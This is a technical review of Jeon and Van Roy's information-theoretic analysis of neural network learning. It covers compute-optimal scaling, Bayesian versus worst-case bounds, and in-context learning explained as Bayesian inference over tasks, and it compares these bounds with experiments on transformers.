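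$$\frac{11K}{n} + \frac{K(d+4)\ln^2(4T)}{T},$$

where the first term comes from the model being too small and the second from having too little data. Minimising the sum gives a parameter count that grows as $\sqrt{C}$, up to logarithmic factors, and therefore a dataset that grows at the same rate. For ten inputs and a budget of $10^{12}$, the best split is about 176,000 parameters and 5.7 million examples. A budget a hundred times larger raises the parameters 8.7-fold and the examples 11.5-fold.

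Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) had already found the same rule of equal growth by training many transformers on text. This agreement supports the calculation, but less than it seems to. The calculation minimises an upper bound, so the true optimum could lie elsewhere if one term of the bound is looser than the other. The square-root rule also follows whenever the two kinds of error fall at the same rate, whatever that rate is.

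The theory predicts that error falls faster than Hoffmann and colleagues found. In their fit, error falls as the 0.34th power of the parameter count and the 0.28th power of the dataset size. In the theory both powers are 1, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the part of the error due to limited data therefore takes about twice as many examples in the theory and about twelve times as many in the fit. Jeon and Van Roy interpret the difference as a sign that training algorithms could be improved. But they derived the faster rate for a network with one hidden layer, and there may be more to learn from text. By their theorem, even an ideal learner's average error would fall only as $T^{-0.28}$ if the information to be learned from $T$ examples kept growing as $T^{0.72}$.

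### Average case against worst case

Most learning theory uses a different standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A typical PAC result guarantees that, for any distribution of the data, the learned model's excess error will be below some level with high probability. Jeon and Van Roy argue that guarantees this general have to be loose. Suppose the label depends only on the first of 1,000 inputs in one problem, and on all of them in another. The first problem should be easier, but a bound based on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, is the same for both. Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that bounds of this kind can be vacuous for deep networks whose actual error is small.

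This point is fair, but the Bayesian bounds for the two problems differ only if the priors do. Under a prior in which all 1,000 inputs matter, the bound is the one for 1,000 weights. PAC theorists have also developed bounds that depend on the data, and Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this approach to obtain far tighter bounds for deep networks. Jeon and Van Roy still object that such bounds usually have to be computed numerically for each case, while theirs are formulas.

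The goal in minimax theory is instead to minimize error under the worst possible θ. The redundancy-capacity theorem states that the smallest achievable worst-case error equals the channel capacity divided by $T$, where the capacity is the largest value of $I(H_T;\theta)$ that any prior could produce. The theorem that error equals information is the average-case counterpart of this much older result, and Jeon and Van Roy acknowledge that the connection has long been known. Yang and Barron (1999) likewise proved an upper bound of the form "complexity divided by $T$, plus ε", where complexity is metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of candidates needed to come within ε of every possibility.

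Jeon and Van Roy concede that each of their results probably has a minimax equivalent, but they argue that the Bayesian version is more convenient. An ordinary Gaussian prior gives good bounds for a deep network, whereas a minimax analysis needs a carefully chosen set of possible networks, and a naive choice gives vacuous bounds.

The game with eight boxes shows the drawback of this convenience. A forecaster guarding against the worst case gives each box a probability of 1/8 and loses 3 bits wherever the prize is. A forecaster who believes the rumour about box 1 expects to lose only 2.4 bits, but loses 3.8 if the prize is elsewhere. The bounds for neural networks carry the same risk, because they hold on average over networks with random weights of a particular scale, and real data may not be generated that way.

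### The missing cost of computation

Because the ideal learner has unlimited computing power, it can also be a poor guide to what a real learner can do. For example, if the data are a stream of bits from a secure cipher with a 128-bit key, the key is the only unknown. The ideal learner's total error is therefore at most 128 bits, or an average of 0.00013 bits per step over a million steps. A learner that cannot break the cipher has an error of a full bit at every step. Mutual information measures what can be learned from the data in principle, which may be far more than any feasible algorithm can learn.

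The defence is mainly experimental. Jeon and colleagues generated data from "teacher" networks with one hidden layer and a single output, then trained other networks on those data by stochastic gradient descent. They drew the teachers from two priors, one with independent weights and one that is nonparametric, meaning it does not fix in advance how many parameters matter. Under both priors, the amount of data these trained networks needed came close to the ideal learner's rate.

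The experiment with Adam comes from Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy's *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (2022). For an ideal learner, the number of examples needed to reach an expected error ε grows as the number of parameters divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the size of the teacher or halving the error roughly doubles the data required. The experiment found that Adam matches this rate. Zhu and colleagues point out that known negative results about what such algorithms can learn concern the worst case, so they need not contradict this finding. A random teacher may be much easier to learn than one chosen to be difficult.

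These experiments are in some tension with the interpretation of the scaling laws. Gradient descent comes close to the ideal rate on small random teachers, yet Jeon and Van Roy suspect that it falls far short of that rate on text. Both could be true if the shortfall comes from deeper networks or from the structure of language. The experiments cannot settle this, because they used networks with one hidden layer and no language data.

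## In-context learning: how examples in a prompt reduce error

If a prompt gives a language model three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the fourth translation. Its weights do not change while it reads the prompt. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to improve at a task from examples in its prompt. It is puzzling because a prompt contains very little data, while the bounds for neural networks in the previous section require a lot.

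Jeon and colleagues treat in-context learning as a form of meta-learning, in which a learner uses what many related tasks have in common to learn new ones faster. Each task is a document, and the prompt is the start of a new document.

### What documents have in common

The training set has $M$ documents of $T$ tokens each, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each document has its own unknown θ, which sets the probability of each token given the earlier ones. All the documents share another unknown, ψ, which determines how θ varies between them. Given ψ, the documents are independent, and ψ affects a document only through its θ. In an example from Jeon and Van Roy, each θ consists of the parameters of a language model specialised in a field such as medicine or law, and ψ includes how often each type of document appears.

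A mint that makes bent coins has the same structure. Each coin is a document, its tosses are the tokens, its bias is θ, and the mint's mix of biases is ψ. Someone who has tossed thousands of these coins may know that half of them land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. That person needs only a few tosses to tell which kind a new coin is, whereas a newcomer has to consider every possible bias.

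Suppose the ideal learner has read the training documents $D_{1:M}$ and now reads a new document $D$ of τ tokens, where τ is at most $T$. Because error equals information, its total excess error on $D$ is the information $D$ provides about ψ and θ beyond what the training documents provided. The chain rule splits this in two:

$$I(D;\psi,\theta \mid D_{1:M}) = I(D;\psi \mid D_{1:M}) + I(D;\theta \mid \psi).$$

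The last term leaves out the training documents because they contain no further information about the new θ for a learner who knows ψ. As for the other term, each successive document adds, on average, no more information about ψ than the one before it. The new document is no longer than the others, so it adds at most their average, $I(D_{1:M};\psi)/M$. Dividing by τ, and adding the randomness that even a clairvoyant cannot predict, gives a bound on the average log-loss per token:

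$$\mathbb{L}_{\tau} \le \frac{H(D \mid \theta)}{\tau} + \frac{I(D_{1:M};\psi)}{M\tau} + \frac{I(D;\theta \mid \psi)}{\tau}.$$

The first term is irreducible. The second is the error from having to learn ψ, which shrinks as the number of training documents and the length of the prompt grow. The third is the error from having to learn what is particular to the new document, and only a longer prompt reduces it.

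Suppose, as an invented example, that a million training documents contain a million nats of information about ψ. A new document then adds at most one nat, or 0.01 nats per token for a prompt of 100 tokens. Suppose also that the document follows one of 1,024 tasks, and that a learner who knows ψ knows every task completely. Identifying which task the document follows takes at most ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, which is about 0.07 per token. The excess error is therefore at most 0.08 nats per token. The limit is 0.79 for a prompt of ten tokens and 0.008 for a prompt of a thousand. If half of all documents followed the same task and the rest were evenly divided among the others, identifying the task would take only about 4.2 nats.

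The second term depends heavily on the size of the training set. If the same million nats came from only 1,000 documents, the term would be 10 nats per token at τ = 100, close to the 10.8 nats that a learner would lose by guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens.

### Shared representations and mixtures of transformers

The simplest model that Jeon and colleagues work out in full is linear representation learning. Each task is a probability distribution over $d$ outcomes, which depends on $d$ scores. The scores come from multiplying a $d \times r$ matrix, common to all tasks, by $r$ numbers specific to the task, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$. The matrix is ψ, and its prior is uniform over matrices with perpendicular columns of length one. The task's own numbers follow a bell curve, and the observations within a task are independent draws. In the version of Jeon and Van Roy, the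 ideal learner's excess error, averaged over all $M$ tasks, satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{M,T} \le \frac{dr}{2MT}\ln\!\Big(e\Big(1+\frac{M}{r}\Big)\Big) + \frac{r}{2T}\ln\!\Big(e\Big(1+\frac{2T}{r}\Big)\Big).$$

With $d$ = 1,000 and $r$ = 10, the tasks share 10,000 unknown numbers, which the learner can estimate using every observation from every task. Each task also has 10 numbers of its own, which the learner must estimate from that task's observations. Tripuraneni and colleagues (2021) had studied an almost identical problem, and their bound on the error from the shared numbers was larger by a factor of $r$.

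The formula is better at showing how error scales than at predicting its size. For 10,000 tasks with 100 observations each, it gives 0.04 nats for the shared part and 0.20 nats for the individual part. But under this prior, the outcomes are so close to equally likely that a forecaster who assigns them equal probability has an error of only about 0.0005 nats.

The second model is closer to how a language model is trained. Each document comes from one of $N$ transformers like the one in the previous section. The prior on how often each transformer is chosen is a Dirichlet distribution with a scale parameter $R$ much smaller than $N$, so a few transformers generate most of the documents. On average, $M$ documents come from at most $R\ln(1+M/R)$ different transformers. For $R = 100$ and a million documents, this bound is about 920, even if $N$ is a billion.

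If each transformer has about $P$ weights in $L$ layers, the error is at most of the order

$$\frac{R\,P\,L}{MT} + \frac{\ln N}{T},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors in the first term. That term is the cost of learning the weights of the transformers that generated the training documents. The learner can ignore the others, and Jeon and Van Roy obtain a tighter bound in the monograph by exploiting this. The second term is the cost of working out which transformer generated the document at hand. Bai and colleagues (2023) had proved a bound that falls with the number of documents but not with their length. This one falls with both, again without any assumption about mixing times.

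After enough training, the error bound for a new prompt falls to $\ln N/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of transformers and $\tau$ is the prompt's length in tokens. With a billion transformers, that is 0.21 nats per token at 100 tokens, and doubling their number adds only 0.69 nats over the whole prompt. This result depends little on the transformers, since the same term applies to any $N$ tasks that the learner already knows. With a vocabulary of 1,000, these particular transformers generate text so close to random that guessing uniformly gives a lower error than the bound for any prompt shorter than about 20,000 tokens.

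### Why a short prompt can be enough

On this account, the prompt identifies a task that the model has already learned to do. Someone who knows French can recognise a vocabulary list from three pairs of words, though nobody could learn French from them. Training has already removed the large part of the error, which comes from not knowing ψ. The remaining error grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible tasks.

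As evidence, Jeon and colleagues cite an experiment by Min and colleagues (2022), who scrambled the labels of the examples in prompts and found that performance fell only slightly. If the model had been learning the task from the examples, wrong labels should have lowered performance much more. The result fits the idea that examples mainly identify the type of input, the possible answers and the format, but it does not show that the model weighs the possible tasks as an ideal learner would.

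*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that theoretical bounds of this kind are nearly vacuous when a prompt has only a few examples, which is where in-context learning is most striking. It also notes that other sound learning methods have similar long-run error rates, so these rates don't show that in-context learning is better than those methods. With 1,024 known tasks, the bound is informative for short prompts, but the first objection may still apply to real language models because nobody knows how many tasks they have learned, or how completely.

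### Other explanations

The Bayesian idea comes from Xie and colleagues (2022). They modelled the training text as a mixture of hidden concepts, each generating text through a hidden Markov model, a simple process that moves between unobserved states. The examples in a prompt all follow one concept, and the language model infers which. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes their main result as asymptotic, meaning that a model that predicts according to its training distribution approaches the best possible performance as the number of examples goes to infinity. Jeon and colleagues keep the idea of inference but consider the assumptions contrived. They also object that an asymptotic result cannot explain learning from short prompts, whereas their own bound holds at every length up to $T$.

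Other work studies how transformers learn in context. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) and Akyürek and colleagues (2022) showed that transformers can carry out gradient descent while processing a prompt. For example, if the prompt lists inputs and outputs of an unknown linear function, successive attention layers can improve an internal estimate of the function, much as training would improve a small separate model, without changing the network's own weights.

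The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts are compatible, because the first concerns which forecast the model makes and the second how it computes that forecast. In linear regression, gradient descent reaches the best solution if it takes enough steps. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* reports a hypothesis that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent and larger ones come closer because they can take more steps. Jeon and colleagues point out that the work on gradient descent gives no concrete results on how much data is needed, so it cannot be compared directly with their own.

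### Do trained models predict as an ideal learner would?

The bound describes an ideal learner, so it applies to a real model only as far as the model's forecasts come close to the ideal ones. Researchers can measure the gap when they generate the data themselves, because they can then compute the ideal forecast.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) tests a transformer on several families of problems, each with an exact formula for the Bayesian prediction. After training on 12.8 million prompts, the transformer was tested on 1,000 new ones, where the squared difference between its predictions and the exact Bayesian ones was below 0.01. It did worse than an oracle, a Bayesian predictor with extra information about the task, but the gap almost disappeared after three or four examples.

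In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce samples from the full range of plausible parameter values, a harder task than the prediction required in the other test. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from standard Bayesian methods, which work through each dataset separately. These transformers were trained specifically for Bayesian inference, so the result shows that the architecture can do it, but not that language models do it by default.

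The setup in *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) is the closest match to the two-level model. Feder and Urbanke trained small transformers on artificial sequences, drawing new parameters for each sequence from a fixed family. Their benchmark is an ideal learner that is given the family, which corresponds to ψ, but has to infer each sequence's parameters, which correspond to θ.

One of their tests used coins like those from the mint. They trained one transformer on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Over 256 predictions on the same coins of the first type, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For ideal learners with the corresponding priors, the difference was 2.290 bits. The transformers had evidently learned which coins to expect, and this reduced loss by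 about as much as theory predicts.

In another test, Feder and Urbanke hid the structure of the sequences. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of components that changed independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal learner's error was 0.038 bits per symbol, compared with 0.124 for a Bayesian learner that ignored the pairs. Transformers with two layers did no better than the learner that ignored the pairs, with errors of 0.134 and 0.143 in two runs. Transformers with eight layers, trained on four times as many sequences, reached 0.040. Because size and training increased together, the test can't show how much each change reduced the error.

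They also tested transformers on sequences from outside the training family, by shuffling the symbols of a 64-symbol code that had stayed fixed throughout training. According to the theory, an ideal learner that assumes the wrong family will level off at an error of about 2.24 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. The transformer's error after 1,024 symbols was 2.31 bits. Examples help a model choose among the possibilities it has learned, but they can't eliminate the error that remains when the true process isn't one of those possibilities.

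Feder and Urbanke's largest model had 26 million parameters. They caution that matching an ideal learner's losses does not prove that a network computes Bayesian beliefs. They suggest that attention gathers the relevant counts from the prompt and other layers turn them into a forecast. They expect the network to stop matching the ideal learner when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, which may well be the case for internet text.

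Other results suggest the match is incomplete. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested large language models and found that their predictions violated a condition that Bayesian learners must satisfy when the order of the data does not matter. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* found that in-context learning at first uses examples about as efficiently as a Bayes-optimal method, but falls well behind as the context grows. The ideal learner's excess error keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/τ once it has identified the task, so a long prompt may reduce a real model's error considerably less than the bound implies.
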